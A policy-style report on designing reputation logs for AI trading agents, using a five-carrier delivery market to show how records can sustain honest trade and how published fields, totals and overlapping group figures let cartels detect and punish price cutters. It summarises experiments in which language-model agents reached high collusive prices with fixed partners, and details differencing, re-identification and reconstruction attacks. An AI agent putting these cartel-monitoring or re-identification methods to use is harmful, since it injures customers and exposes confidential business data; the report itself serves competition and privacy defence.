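The model probably understates how well simple records would work in a market where agents choose their partners. Its agents have to trade with whomever they meet, and can punish a bad partner only by cheating it, whereas a shipper can hire another carrier. If the log records only jobs that both sides accepted, the shipper doesn't get a bad mark for avoiding a bad carrier, and the problem with image scoring disappears.

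The limit also affects whether a market recovers from a bad start. In one example, agents stay for five rounds on average and the log wrongly records 2 per cent of honest actions as cheating. With a limit of one mark, the market always settles at the same level of cooperation. With a limit of two, it can settle at more than one level, and a market that starts with mostly bad records ends up at the lowest. Permanent bad records also give agents a strong reason to return under a new name, so the rules on identity are important.

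### Recording what the other side did

In *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (2021), Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky compare records of an agent's own actions with records that also cover what its partners did to it. They say eBay and Amazon Marketplace use the simpler kind, because users can't see how a partner's earlier partners behaved. On Airbnb, users can look up the feedback those earlier partners received.

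If the log records both sides' actions, an agent that cheats can keep its good standing when its partner cheated too. This rule doesn't require the partner's earlier record, because in equilibrium an agent in good standing cheats only when one of the two is in bad standing. It therefore avoids the endless chain of checks that standing rules require. If agents stay long enough and the log contains few errors, such records can sustain honest trade whatever the values of g and l.

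Records of an agent's own actions achieve less, though more than the 2020 model suggests. Clark and colleagues find that nearly all trades can be honest if strategic complementarity is strong enough, or if there is some complementarity and the gain from cheating is small. Otherwise there is no honest trade, at least in the kinds of equilibrium they consider. They exclude equilibria where two partners settle on an outcome that is worse for both than another they could have sustained.

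Where complementarity is strong but cheating is tempting, the improvement depends on "supercooperators", agents whose records require them to be honest with everyone, even partners who are about to cheat them. By accepting those losses, they avoid further bad marks, so fewer agents end up with records that lead them to cheat everybody. The solution is clever, but it would be hard to explain to an agent's owner why the agent should keep serving known cheats. Adding one field to record the other side's conduct looks easier.

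### A handful of past dealings

In both models, the log can summarise an agent's whole history. *Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2017) instead assumes that an agent sees only a few randomly chosen actions from its partner's past before each trade. It also assumes that a small share of agents behave in a fixed way whatever the incentives, as some badly programmed agents surely would.

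If g is greater than l, cooperation fails however many actions an agent can see. Cheating then pays best against partners who are likely to be honest, so agents tend to be honest with partners who have a bad history, and an agent that always cheats does better than one that doesn't. If g is less than l, two observations are enough. Agents are honest with a partner whose sample shows no cheating, sometimes cheat one whose sample shows it once, and cheat one whose sample shows it twice or more. A single observation is enough only if g is at most 1.

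Heller and Mohlin also vary what each observation contains:

| What an agent sees of each past trade | When full cooperation can last |
|---|---|
| The partner's action | g is less than l |
| Only whether both sides were honest | g is less than (l + 1)/2 |
| Both sides' actions | g is less than (l + 1)/2 |
| The partner's action, but only if the other side was honest | Always |

The first three rows assume at least two observations. The record in the last row contains less information than the one above it, but supports cooperation in more cases. If nobody sees how an agent treated a cheat, the agent can punish cheats without harming its reputation. When both sides' actions are visible, readers have to infer why an agent cheated, and their suspicions can spread.

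This seems to contradict the 2021 result, in which records of both sides' actions always suffice. But in that model the log can use the other side's action to update an agent's standing, whereas Heller and Mohlin's agents see a few raw outcomes. Both results favour a log that records both sides' actions but publishes only an agent's failures towards partners who kept their side of the deal.

A small sample can also tell a shipper most of what it needs to know about each of the five carriers without revealing the carrier's volume. Suppose the shipper sees ten randomly chosen deliveries and rejects any carrier with two or more late ones. A carrier that is late 3 per cent of the time fails about 3 times in 100, and one that is late 30 per cent of the time fails about 85 times in 100. The shipper sees ten deliveries whether the carrier made 1,000 that week or 2,000.

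### Language models with a record to read

Experiments with AI agents give less clear results. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six large language models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash. They told each model to maximise its own points in four games. In the reputation experiments, partners changed every round, and after each round there was an 80 per cent chance of another.

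The simpler record showed what had happened in the partner's last three rounds. The richer one also covered the rounds of the partner's earlier partners, and of their partners in turn. For comparison, all six models also played each game once without any record, and repeatedly with the same partner. In this table, 0 means the payoff if everyone defects, and 100 the payoff if everyone cooperates:

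| Game | No record | Simpler record | Richer record | Same partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 10 | 41 | 36 | 77 |
| Public goods | 3 | 17 | 10 | 33 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 6 | 4 | 2 | 36 |
| Trust game | 9 | 67 | 43 | 89 |
| Average | 7 | 32 | 23 | 59 |

The simpler record did better on average in every game and for each of the six models. The averages, 32 ± 14 and 23 ± 10, have wide margins of error, mostly because the four games differ so much from one another. There is no sign that the extra information helped, but nearly two-thirds of the gap comes from the trust game, so it's too early to conclude that extra information generally does harm.

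The traveller's dilemma matters most for cartels, because Tewolde and colleagues describe it as a contest between two sellers. Each picks a price from 2 to 5, and the lower-priced seller wins business from the other. "Cooperation" here means both charge 5, which is bad for their customers. Neither record helped the models do this with changing partners, although both helped a lot in the trust game. That's encouraging for shared logs, but the five carriers face the same rivals every week. With a fixed partner, the models got 36 per cent of the way to the high price, and all the way in a simulation where users kept switching to the models that earned most.

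The models also departed from the theory in several ways. In the prisoner's dilemma, under both kinds of record, they cooperated less when future rounds were more likely, even though this should make a good reputation more valuable. They also cooperated less when the history was longer. They punished defectors as expected, defecting against 80 to 100 per cent of partners who had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history, which gives an agent little reason to build a good record.

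Two other studies found that reputation helped much more. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) let agents write assessments of each other, score them from −1 to 1, pass on gossip and cut ties with partners they distrusted. This system prevented cooperation from collapsing in a prisoner's dilemma and two games about sharing and investing. Agents with good reputations formed clusters and shut out the others. Removing any one part of the system reduced cooperation, so the written record doesn't explain the whole effect. The agents also preferred to pass on good news rather than bad, which suggests that a log shouldn't rely on agents volunteering to report failures.

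*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used a donation game in which no pair met twice. After each round, the recipient could post a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. In theory, cooperation is possible if agents value the next round at least c/b as much as the present one. Image scoring has the same minimum ratio, but there it applies to the share of partners who know a score rather than to patience.

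Without messages, six of the eight models never helped, and the other two helped 8 and 36 per cent of the time. With messages, all eight helped between 60 and 100 per cent of the time. Models built for reasoning generally cooperated more when the future mattered more, as theory predicts but contrary to the result in *CoopEval*. But each agent apparently made only four decisions as a donor, judging by the scores, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well such a system would work over months.

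Zhu and colleagues then replaced the messages with a single digit, 1 or 0. Cooperation fell sharply when nobody had told the agents that 1 meant good. Explaining this helped, but several models still cooperated less than they had with full messages. One bit may therefore be enough in theory but too little for some of these models, at least if its only definition is "good" or "bad". Free text would give them more context, but it also gives cartel members somewhere to hide signals. A more precise definition, such as "failed to deliver on time although the shipper had met its obligations", might be safer. Tewolde and colleagues left for future work how models respond when the record itself defines which conduct is good.

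## Which facts to record and which to withhold

A log can record that a carrier failed to deliver on time, even though the shipper had met its obligations, without mentioning a price. Under a performance-only rule, the log would contain only facts of this kind. Each record would show whether the carrier delivered, whether it was on time, whether the service met the specification and how any dispute ended. It would leave out prices, quantities, capacities and plans. Shippers would still have to ask carriers for quotes and whether they have vans available. They can't learn which carriers are punctual by asking, because an unreliable carrier will also claim to be on time.

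Here is how the rule treats the furniture shop's order, with fields added for the specification and disputes:

| Field | What the next shipper learns | What a rival carrier learns | Publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier | Whom the record describes | Whom to punish | Yes |
| Shipper | Whether the customer is real | Which customers have switched | No |
| Time | Whether the record is recent | When business picked up | Roughly |
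| On-time delivery | Punctuality | Possibly that the carrier is overstretched | Yes |
| Met specification | Care with the goods | Almost nothing | Yes |
| Dispute outcome | Whether the carrier corrects mistakes | The price, if the dispute was about the bill | Outcome only |
| Price | What others paid | The price cut itself | No |
| Quantity | Experience with large orders | Sales | No |
| Spare capacity | Whether to ask for a quote | How much more business the carrier can take | No |
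| Comment | Details of the job | Whatever the writer put in | No |

The rule hurts shippers, who could bargain better if they knew that somebody else had paid 118. The shipper's name can also help a cartel, because some cartels assign each customer to one member. As Harrington and Skrzypacz point out, any sale to another member's customer is then a perfect signal of a deviation.

### What a job count reveals

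A rival that reads a single record without a price can't tell whether the shop paid 118 or 120. But if the log publishes every record, or a total for each carrier, the rival can compare how many jobs each carrier got. In the week of the secret price cut, the fifth carrier got 2,000 jobs and the others got 750 each, so the rival can tell that only the fifth carrier cut its price.

Harrington and Skrzypacz found that the threat of a general price war can't sustain collusion on such information, but they assume that a slightly lower price attracts only slightly more business. In a variant where every buyer goes to the cheapest seller, the threat can sustain collusion if there are many buyers and the sellers are patient, because one seller will hardly ever win every order by luck. If five carriers charge the same price and ten buyers choose at random, the chance that one carrier wins every order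 is about one in two million. Shopping agents that always take the lowest quote would bring a market closer to this case.

Compensation payments work without any price war. In the model, each member pays a fixed sum for every unit it sells, and the other members share the money equally. Suppose the five carriers set the payment at 16 per delivery. A carrier that takes a job from a rival pays 16, and also loses the 4 it would have received if the rival had kept the job. The total of 20 wipes out the profit on a delivery at the cartel price of 120. At 118 the carrier loses money on every job it takes:

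| Week of the secret price cut | Fifth carrier | Each other carrier |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 2,000 | 750 |
| Profit before payments | 36,000 | 15,000 |
| Pays to the others | 32,000 | 12,000 |
| Receives from the others | 12,000 | 17,000 |
| Final profit | 16,000 | 20,000 |

The price cutter ends up with less than the 20,000 it would have earned by charging 120, and the loyal carriers lose nothing. In a weak week, all five make 750 deliveries and their payments cancel out, so nobody has to guess why sales were low.

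Members still have to pay voluntarily, and they do because a refusal ends the collusion for good. A carrier that won all 5,000 jobs would owe 80,000, or four weeks of cartel profit, which is worth paying if the cartel is likely to last. Members can disguise the payments as purchases from one another at inflated prices, as the graphite electrode and vitamin cartels did. Carriers could do this by subcontracting deliveries to one another.

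The model overstates how high a cartel could push prices, because its customers buy the same amount at any price. It also assumes that cartel members know each other's true sales. The citric acid cartel had to pay auditors for this information, but a log with job counts would provide it for free.

### Ratings that reveal prices and capacity

A log can also reveal prices it never publishes. Suppose the log weights each delivery by its price, so that an expensive failure lowers a carrier's rating more than a cheap one. If a carrier makes ten deliveries at the cartel price of 120 and one is late, its rating is exactly 90 per cent. If it charged 118 for the late one, its rating is 90.15 per cent, and a rival that knows the cartel price can work out the discount.

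The weights cancel out if the carrier gives every customer the same discount, so this leak mainly exposes selective price cuts. A score that adds up the value of completed work is worse. The fifth carrier's score would rise by 236,000 in the week of the price cut, and anyone who knew it had completed 2,000 jobs could work out an average value of 118 per job.

Punctuality can reveal how busy a carrier is. Suppose the fifth carrier is normally late with 3 per cent of its deliveries, but this rises to 10 per cent in the week when its deliveries double. Bad weather would probably slow all five carriers, so if only one becomes less punctual, rivals have reason to suspect that it has taken on more work, though a few broken vans could also be the cause. Rivals might also learn that the carrier is full and can't take more of their customers for the moment.

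The log has to include punctuality, because shippers need it more than any other field, but it can give a yearly figure instead of a weekly one. The fifth carrier's bad week would lower its yearly punctuality only from 97 per cent to 96.7, which still rounds to 97.

### Three ways to hide the volume

The simplest fix is to publish each carrier's on-time rate without its number of deliveries. The log then shows 97 per cent for the fifth carrier whether it made 1,000 deliveries or 2,000. But shippers can't tell an established carrier from one that has made only three deliveries, all on time. A carrier that is late 30 per cent of the time has a 34 per cent chance of making its first three deliveries on time.

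A rate can also reveal the number of jobs if the log updates it after every job. One more late delivery lowers the rate by about 0.1 percentage points after 1,000 jobs but only 0.05 after 2,000. A rival could place an order itself, wait for a late delivery and see how far the rate falls. Rounding the rate to a whole percentage makes this much harder.

Grouping job counts into bands helps shippers recognise beginners. If the log shows only whether a carrier has completed at least 100 jobs, all five carriers pass that mark within a week, and the log reveals nothing more about their job counts. It still reveals how quickly a newcomer reached 100. The operator also has to set the boundaries far from the volumes at which established carriers work, because a band for carriers with more than 1,500 jobs a week would immediately expose the price cutter.

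The third repair is to test every carrier on a random sample of the same number of deliveries. The earlier test, which rejects any carrier with two or more late deliveries in ten, works well against very unreliable carriers but catches only 26 per cent of those that are late 10 per cent of the time. If shippers instead sample 100 deliveries and reject carriers with more than six late ones, they catch 88 per cent of this group and wrongly reject no more good carriers than before.

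Sampling can still reveal a carrier's volume if the log draws a new sample for each request and readers can recognise individual jobs. Two samples of 100 will share about ten jobs if the carrier has made 1,000 deliveries and about five if it has made 2,000, so a rival could estimate the total from the overlap. The log should therefore draw one sample per period, show it to everyone and remove anything that identifies a job. A sample of 100 combined with the 100-job band looks like the best of these options, because shippers can see how much evidence there is but not how busy an established carrier has been.

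### Padding with trivial jobs

The main objection to hiding volume and value is that a carrier can pad its record with easy jobs. It might deliver 90 letters on time for a friend next door, then ten sofas, three of them late. Its record would show 97 per cent of jobs on time, although 30 per cent of the sofas were late. A random sample of its jobs would also be mostly letters.

Publishing the number of jobs wouldn't solve this, because every letter raises the count too. It might even make padding more attractive. The letters can be identified by their value, but publishing exact values would bring back the problem with prices.

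A reasonable compromise is to rate deliveries separately in broad size classes, such as those costing less than 50, from 50 to 500, and more than 500. A shipper with a sofa would look at the middle class, which includes deliveries at both 118 and 120. The boundaries again need care, since one at 119 would separate those two prices and help a cartel charging 120. The log could also sample customers instead of jobs, so that the friend's 90 letters count no more than one order from anybody else. The carrier would then need many fake customers, so how well this works depends on how hard it is to create a new identity.

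### Plans for the future

Agents might also want to log their plans, such as how many vans they will run next month or when they will raise prices. Plans can't show who cut a price last week. Doyle and Snyder (1999), in *Information Sharing and Competition in the Motor Vehicle Industry*, point out that plans therefore wouldn't help the kind of cartel Green and Porter described, whereas reliable data on past production or sales would. But competitors may use plans to settle on a common course. *Facilitating Tacit Collusion* suggests that public forecasts may help firms coordinate, while talk about recent sales at trade association events helps them monitor one another.

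For decades, American carmakers announced how many cars they expected to build up to six months ahead, and a trade journal published these plans and their revisions. Doyle and Snyder compared nearly 7,000 of the plans from 1965 to 1995 with later plans and actual production. Rivals should have reduced their own output if a high plan signalled that a company had low costs, and increased it if the plan signalled strong demand for cars in general.

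When Ford's first plan was 1,000 cars higher, General Motors raised its next plan by 196 cars. An extra 1,000 cars in General Motors' plan a month ahead also led Ford to build 86 more.

Strikes provided a useful comparison because they affect one company's ability to build cars, not the demand for them. If a strike cut Ford's output by 100,000 cars in a month, General Motors built about 33,000 more. But when Ford announced a low plan, rivals cut production, which suggests that the plans contained news about demand.

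The results also count against some theories of collusion. If General Motors had announced high production to warn smaller companies that they were building too much, and the warnings had worked, those companies would have cut back, but they did not. The companies also do not appear to have bargained by announcing low output and gradually raising it, since their plans were on average about 6 per cent higher than actual production, and early plans overshot by more than late ones.

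However, Doyle and Snyder could not rule out collusion, because companies that were jointly maximising their profits would also build more when they expected strong demand. They called the evidence for collusive communication "at best mixed".

*Tacit Collusion and Voluntary Disclosure* reaches a less favourable conclusion from forecasts by the three big American carmakers. Its model predicts that companies colluding through disclosure will disclose more when demand is low, because cheating then gains them little, and when they care more about long-term profit. The forecasts did become more frequent, more accurate and longer-range in both situations. This fits collusion, but companies might also plan more carefully in a slump because unsold cars cost them money.

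The car evidence doesn't settle whether publishing plans is harmful, but a reputation log doesn't need plans. A plan isn't evidence that a carrier keeps its promises, and a shipper that needs a van can ask for one. The log does need the delivery time a carrier promised a particular shipper, but it can compare that with the actual time and publish only whether the delivery was late.

Leaving plans out of the log won't keep them secret if companies announce them elsewhere. *Corporate Disclosure as a Tacit Coordination Mechanism* found that after cartel enforcement increased, American companies disclosed more in their financial reports about their customers, contracts and products.

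### What agent-reputation proposals would log

*Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes fairly close to the performance-only rule. It scores agents on how many tasks they complete, how promptly they work, what resources they contribute and whether the records they submit are consistent. Recent conduct counts for more than old conduct. The regulator keeps the raw records, including prompts, responses and tool use, in its own database. A blockchain stores only a cryptographic hash of each batch, some basic details and the regulator's decisions.

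Of the four measures, resource contribution is the most worrying for competition, because for a carrier it could mean the number of vans it makes available. If the log published that part of the score separately, rivals would learn the carrier's capacity. The number of batches could also reveal demand, since each batch contains 128 records. If every delivery produced one record, an ordinary week would fill 39 batches and a weak week only 29, which would help carriers loyal to a cartel tell weak demand from a price cut.

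Hu and colleagues would penalise agents that submit false evidence or collude to manipulate feedback. Those penalties wouldn't affect the carrier with the letters if it delivered them and reported the deliveries truthfully. Their experiments measured how well the system detected attacks and how quickly it worked, but not whether its reputation scores predicted good service.

Tomašev and colleagues recommend a ledger that would record much more, including the key parameters behind each decision, so that overseers can trace harm to its cause. For a carrier's pricing agent, those parameters might include the lowest price it would accept, which rivals would find even more useful than its past prices. But the proposal also includes searching transaction data for signs of price-fixing, which an overseer can hardly do without prices. The operator may therefore have to record some fields that it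 must never show to competitors.

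## Averages, minimum counts and the recovery of individual actions

An operator that records prices but can't show them to competitors might still publish aggregates, which are totals or averages over several agents. For example, it could report that the five carriers made 5,000 deliveries this week at an average price of 119.20. A shipper with a quote of 125 could use that to bargain, and a firm thinking of entering the market would learn how large it is.

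In the week of the secret price cut, the log would show an average of 119.20. It would have shown 120 if everybody had charged 120, so the four loyal carriers learn that somebody undercut them. But they don't learn who it was, and the case for aggregation depends on their not knowing. A cartel that can't identify the price cutter can't make that carrier compensate the others. It can only punish everybody with a price war, which costs the loyal members money too.

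*Information exchange in cartels* (Awaya and Krishna, 2020) connects this reasoning to a 1986 model by Radner, Myerson and Maskin, in which business partners see only what they produce together. That model allows much less cooperation than one where partners can see each other's choices. It lacks what theorists call "pairwise identifiability", which means that for any two members, the evidence differs depending on which of them deviated. An average of 119.20 fails this condition because it would be the same whether the fourth or the fifth carrier cut its price.

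Competition authorities, including the European Commission, have largely accepted the argument. Awaya and Krishna note that Japan's Fair Trade Commission has permitted exchanges that don't clearly show individual companies' figures.

### A total that gives away a price cut

Awaya and Krishna tested the argument in a model based on Stigler's. The firms sell similar but not identical products and set their prices in secret. Each firm's sales depend on all the prices, its own luck and shocks to the whole market. Each firm sees only its own sales. If sales are noisy enough, a firm that loses customers learns little about whether a rival cut its price, and the industry's profits are low in every equilibrium. They then let a trade association publish accurate total sales and nothing else. Under some conditions, there is an equilibrium in which the firms earn nearly as much as a monopolist.

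Firms can keep their prices high while their total sales stay near the normal level, and start a price war if the total jumps. This works because customers who switch between sellers don't change the total, so it usually varies much less than any one firm's sales. A price cut also attracts some customers who would otherwise have bought nothing, so it probably raises the total. The firms never find out who cut the price, but they don't need to, because the price war hurts the price cutter along with everyone else.

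Suppose that lower prices attract new business to the carriers' market. Each carrier's weekly deliveries vary around 1,000 with a standard deviation of 200, mostly because shippers switch, while the total varies around 5,000 with a standard deviation of only 50. One carrier then cuts its price slightly, takes 100 deliveries from each of its four rivals and wins 250 new ones. If the variation follows a normal distribution, two possible alarms work as follows:

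| Alarm | Chance of going off without a price cut | Chance of going off with one |
|---|---|---|
| A particular rival makes fewer than 600 deliveries | 2.3% | 6.7% |
| The total exceeds 5,125 | 0.6% | 99.4% |

A carrier that watches only its own deliveries would miss most price cuts. If it watched the total, it would catch nearly all of them, with a mistaken price war about once every three years.

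The result depends on steady demand. If the total had a standard deviation of 500 instead of 50, the second alarm would go off in 40 per cent of weeks without a price cut and 60 per cent of weeks with one, which is hardly better than guessing. Awaya and Krishna also prove only that a highly profitable equilibrium exists, and firms might not find it. But shopping agents that compare quotes for every order could make each carrier's sales less predictable without affecting total demand much, and a published total would help a cartel most under those conditions.

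A cartel of copper plumbing tube makers at first exchanged each company's sales figures, but later relied on combined statistics for all the companies from the World Bureau of Metal Statistics, published monthly at first and then quarterly. The companies may have had other ways to check on each other, or may have thought that totals would look more innocent, so the case doesn't prove that totals alone were enough for monitoring. In *Collusion and Information Exchange*, a survey of the theory, Awaya (2019) concludes that exchanging either individual or total sales can sometimes be anticompetitive, compared with a market where each firm sees only its own sales.

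### Subtracting what the insiders know

In the original carrier example, the price cut attracts no new business, so the total stays at 5,000 and an outsider learns nothing from it. But a loyal carrier whose own jobs fall from 1,000 to 750 while the total stays the same knows that a rival took them. All four loyal carriers can work this out on the same day without contacting each other.

The 1996 conditions on the number and size of contributors wouldn't stop this. If the operator checks shares over a full year, even the price cutter has only 20.4 per cent.

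The loyal carriers still have to find out who took their jobs if they want compensation. They can do this by differencing, which means recovering an individual figure by subtracting known figures, or one published total from another. The more carriers pool their own figures, the more they learn:

| Loyal carriers in the pool | Their own jobs | Jobs left for the rest | Average for each of the rest |
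|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 750 | 4,250 | 1,063 |
| 2 | 1,500 | 3,500 | 1,167 |
| 3 | 2,250 | 2,750 | 1,375 |
| 4 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Four carriers working together can recover the fifth's figure exactly. Three can already estimate the price cutter's figure, because the fourth loyal carrier has probably also made about 750 deliveries, which leaves about 2,000 for the price cutter. They can't tell which of the two remaining carriers it is.

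The price cutter might join the pool and lie about its deliveries. If it claims 1,000, the five claims add up to 4,000, but the published total is 5,000, so somebody must have left out 1,000. A total can therefore be used to detect underreporting even when it doesn't reveal who lied. Similarly, according to Awaya and Krishna, the sorbates cartel checked its members' reported sales against the export figures they had given to the government.

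When there are only two sellers, either can work out the other's figure without help by subtracting its own from the total. In 1999, Japan's Fair Trade Commission refused to let the titanium sponge industry exchange even total figures, because it consisted of two firms.

Changes in membership also allow differencing. Suppose a sixth carrier joins the log in July and the operator recalculates June's total to include it. If the total rises from 5,000 to 5,600, the new carrier made 600 deliveries in June. Without the recalculation, a rival would have to compare June's total with July's, and changes in demand would make the estimate less accurate.

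Overlapping groups are harder for an operator to notice. Suppose the log publishes these totals for the week of the price cut:

| Group | Members | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| All carriers | First to fifth | 5,000 |
| Electric vans | First, second, third | 2,250 |
| Weekend service | First, second, fourth | 2,250 |
| Refrigerated vans | Third, fourth, fifth | 3,500 |

Every group has at least three members, and no carrier made more than 57 per cent of its group's deliveries. But subtracting the refrigerated group from the total shows that the first two carriers made 1,500 deliveries together. The electric and weekend groups add up to 4,500, which counts the first two carriers twice and the third and fourth once each. The third and fourth therefore made 4,500 − 3,000 = 1,500 together. Subtracting that from the refrigerated group leaves 2,000 for the fifth carrier. Anyone who knows which vans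 and services each carrier has can work this out, including a rival that has no contact with the other carriers.

### How meat processors identified each other

Agri Stats hid the identities of companies and plants in its reports, but according to the Department of Justice's complaint, processors routinely worked them out. Tyson held regular meetings to identify its competitors' pork plants, which it called the "naming process". An employee of Mountaire, a chicken producer, considered this work part of her official duties. At Butterball, which sells turkey, an employee boasted: "I can pick the companies for rankings with 100% certainty."

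Processors recognised some plants by an unusual product or way of operating, then followed them through the other reports. Tyson's director of competitive intelligence testified that Agri Stats often gave figures to four decimal places, which let him find the same number elsewhere. Suppose 100 plants have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. With four decimals, the chance that a given plant shares its score with another is about 1 per cent, so the score almost always identifies the plant. With two decimals, the chance is 63 per cent. A log that publishes a carrier's punctuality next to its name and again in an anonymous table can reveal which entry is the carrier's in the same way, unless it rounds the figures heavily.

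The reports also made differencing easy. One line of a weekly chicken report, for a type of marinated drumstick, listed a processor's own sales and average price alongside the industry's. That product had eight sellers, so a processor that subtracted its own figures could learn only the average price of the other seven. But some products had just two sellers, and there subtraction revealed the other seller's average price. Suppose one seller sold 1,000 cases at 120 each, and the report shows industry sales of 3,000 cases at an average of 118.67. Industry revenue was about 356,000. Subtracting the first seller's 120,000 leaves about 236,000 for the other seller's 2,000 cases, or about 118 per case.

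Agri Stats listed the participating plants at the start of each report, and at least one subscriber said that it would cancel certain reports without this list. Some processors told Agri Stats that its subscribers were identifying each other, but it did nothing to stop them, according to the complaint. Its staff sometimes gave out the information themselves, which no minimum count can prevent. In 2016, an account manager told Cargill how many cents its ground turkey price was above or below other suppliers' at Walmart and two other grocery chains.

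The settlement bans staff from helping anyone identify contributors. It allows, but doesn't require, Agri Stats to forbid outside buyers from identifying them. A shared log could have similar terms of use, but a cartel willing to fix prices would probably break those terms too.

### When a log answers too many questions

The overlapping groups had exact totals. Making each answer slightly inexact gives only limited protection if readers can ask many questions, as Dinur and Nissim (2003) showed in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*.

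In this model, a database is a list of n records, each holding a 0 or a 1. In a delivery log, a 1 could mean that the shipper paid less than 120. Readers can't see any record, but they can choose any set of deliveries and ask how many in that set cost less than 120. Each answer may be wrong by up to E in either direction.

Suppose first that a reader asks about every possible set and then searches for a list of 0s and 1s that fits all the answers. At least one such list exists, because the true list fits. Any list the reader finds can differ from the true one in at most 4E places, for the following reason:

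- For any set, the reader's list and the true list both give counts within E of the published answer, so the two counts differ by at most 2E.
- Take the set of all deliveries where the reader's list has a 1 and the true list has a 0. The two counts differ by the size of this set, so it contains at most 2E deliveries.
- The same is true of the deliveries where the reader's list has a 0 and the true list has a 1, which makes at most 4E mistakes altogether.

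With 1,000 deliveries and errors of up to 10, the reader would get at least 96 per cent of them right. But nobody can ask about every possible set drawn from those deliveries, because the number of sets has 302 digits.

A second result shows that if the errors are small compared with the square root of n, a reader can reconstruct nearly the whole list from about n(log n)² questions. For 1,000 deliveries, the square root is about 32, and the number of questions is roughly 100,000 if the logarithm has base 2. An agent could easily ask that many, though a person would find it tedious. The threshold describes how the errors must grow as the database grows, so an error of 33 isn't automatically safe.

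*Differential privacy and noisy confidentiality concepts for European population statistics* (2020) draws two possible defences from this. A statistical office can use random errors with no fixed maximum, or it can limit how many results it publishes. The paper adds that the errors have to grow with the number of results. An operator therefore has to decide how many questions the log will answer before choosing how much noise to add.

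The attack also works in practice. *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (2018) describes using it on Diffix, a system that adds some noise to its answers to statistical questions about private data. In a separate simulation with 100 records and 2,550 questions, the attack recovered about 99 per cent of the records when the errors had a standard deviation just below 5. Accuracy fell below 95 per cent only when the standard deviation reached 7, which is close to the square root of 100.

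Not every published table reveals its records. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) stresses that several databases, or even a large number, may fit the same statistics. A log that publishes a dozen fixed totals a month about thousands of deliveries gives readers far too few equations to recover each delivery. But a cartel can do a lot with just the five carriers' totals, which are only five unknowns. In the table of overlapping groups, four equations were enough to find the total that mattered.

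### Rules from official statistics

Statistical offices have a similar problem when they publish business data, because a region's steel output may come almost entirely from one mill. They use several tests to decide which totals are safe to publish. A minimum count requires a certain number of contributors. A dominance rule limits the share of the total that can come from the largest contributor, or from the largest few together.

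The p-percent rule limits how closely the second-largest contributor to a total can estimate the largest contributor's figure. The second-largest contributor can subtract its own figure from the total, which leaves the largest figure plus those of the remaining contributors. The total is unsafe if the remaining contributors' figures add up to less than p per cent of the largest. Offices choose their own value of p, and this report uses 15 as an example.

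Suppose three carriers make 130, 68 and 2 piano deliveries. The total of 200 passes a test like the one for Agri Stats, which requires three contributors and caps each one's share at 70 per cent, because the largest carrier's share is 65 per cent. But the second carrier can subtract its own 68 deliveries and estimate the largest carrier's figure at 132, only 1.5 per cent too high. The p-percent rule would withhold this total because the third carrier's 2 deliveries are less than 15 per cent of the largest carrier's 130.

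Here is how different tests treat four markets:

| Sellers' figures | At least 3 sellers | 3 sellers, none above 70% | 5 sellers, none above 25% | p-percent, with p at 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 and 1,000 | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |
| 130, 68 and 2 | Publish | Publish | Withhold | Withhold |
| 2,000 and four of 750 | Publish | Publish | Withhold | Publish |
| Five of 1,000 | Publish | Publish | Publish | Publish |

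The 25 per cent limit gives strong protection against a single curious seller. If nobody has more than 25 per cent, the two largest sellers have at most half the total, so the others together have at least twice as much as the largest. If the second-largest seller estimates the largest's share by subtracting its own from the total, the estimate will be at least 200 per cent too high.

The protection shrinks when sellers pool their figures. Two of them can still overestimate a third seller's figure by 100 per cent or more, because the three together have at most 75 per cent. But if the shares are 25, 25, 25, 24 and 1 per cent, the sellers with 25, 25 and 24 can subtract their figures from the total and estimate the remaining large seller's share at 26 per cent, which is only 4 per cent too high. In every row of the table, if all the sellers but one pool their figures, they can work out the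 last seller's figure exactly.

An operator could apply the p-percent rule to pools of sellers as well as single sellers. If four of five carriers pool their figures, nothing remains of the total after subtracting those figures and the target's, so the total always fails the rule. An operator who wanted to guard against such a pool would have to withhold the five-carrier total every week, even ordinary ones.

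### Withheld figures, fixed groups and limits on questions

Withholding one unsafe figure is rarely enough if related figures stay public. Suppose the log reports 2,400 deliveries in the north, 1,400 in the south and 5,000 altogether, but withholds the figure for the islands. Anyone can work out that it's 1,200. Statistical offices therefore also withhold a second figure, such as the south's, so that readers know only that the two add up to 2,600. In a table with totals for both rows and columns, every withheld figure needs another withheld in the same row and another in the same column, so protecting one figure usually means withholding at least four.

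Insiders can also work out withheld figures. If only one carrier serves the islands, it already knows the 1,200 and can subtract it from 2,600 to get the figure for the south. The operator needs to check how many figures are withheld and who contributes to each.

Fixed groupings prevent the kind of calculation that exposed the fifth carrier. The operator chooses one set of non-overlapping groups, such as regions, and keeps it for a year. It also adds newcomers in batches. If three carriers that each make 600 deliveries join at the same time, the total rises by 1,800 and an outsider can't tell how it divides among them, but two of the newcomers can work out the third's figure by pooling their own. Batches also delay a new carrier's inclusion in the market figures, although its own punctuality record could start immediately.

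A log that answers questions on demand, instead of publishing a fixed report, needs limits on those questions. Even if every answer must cover at least three carriers, a reader can ask for the total for all five carriers (5,000), then for the first four (3,000), and subtract to get the fifth carrier's 2,000. To block this, the operator must also require each question to leave out either no carriers or at least three. In a market of five, only questions about the whole market meet both conditions. With six carriers, readers could ask about any three, but they could then combine answers for overlapping groups to work out individual figures.

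The operator could also keep a history of its answers and refuse any question whose answer, combined with earlier ones, would reveal an individual action. This works only if the operator can recognise related questions, even when a cartel divides them among its members or one owner divides them among a hundred agents. A refusal can also give information away if the decision to refuse depends on the hidden figure. For example, if the log withholds a weekly average whenever one carrier's share exceeds 25 per cent, a missing average shows that this has happened.

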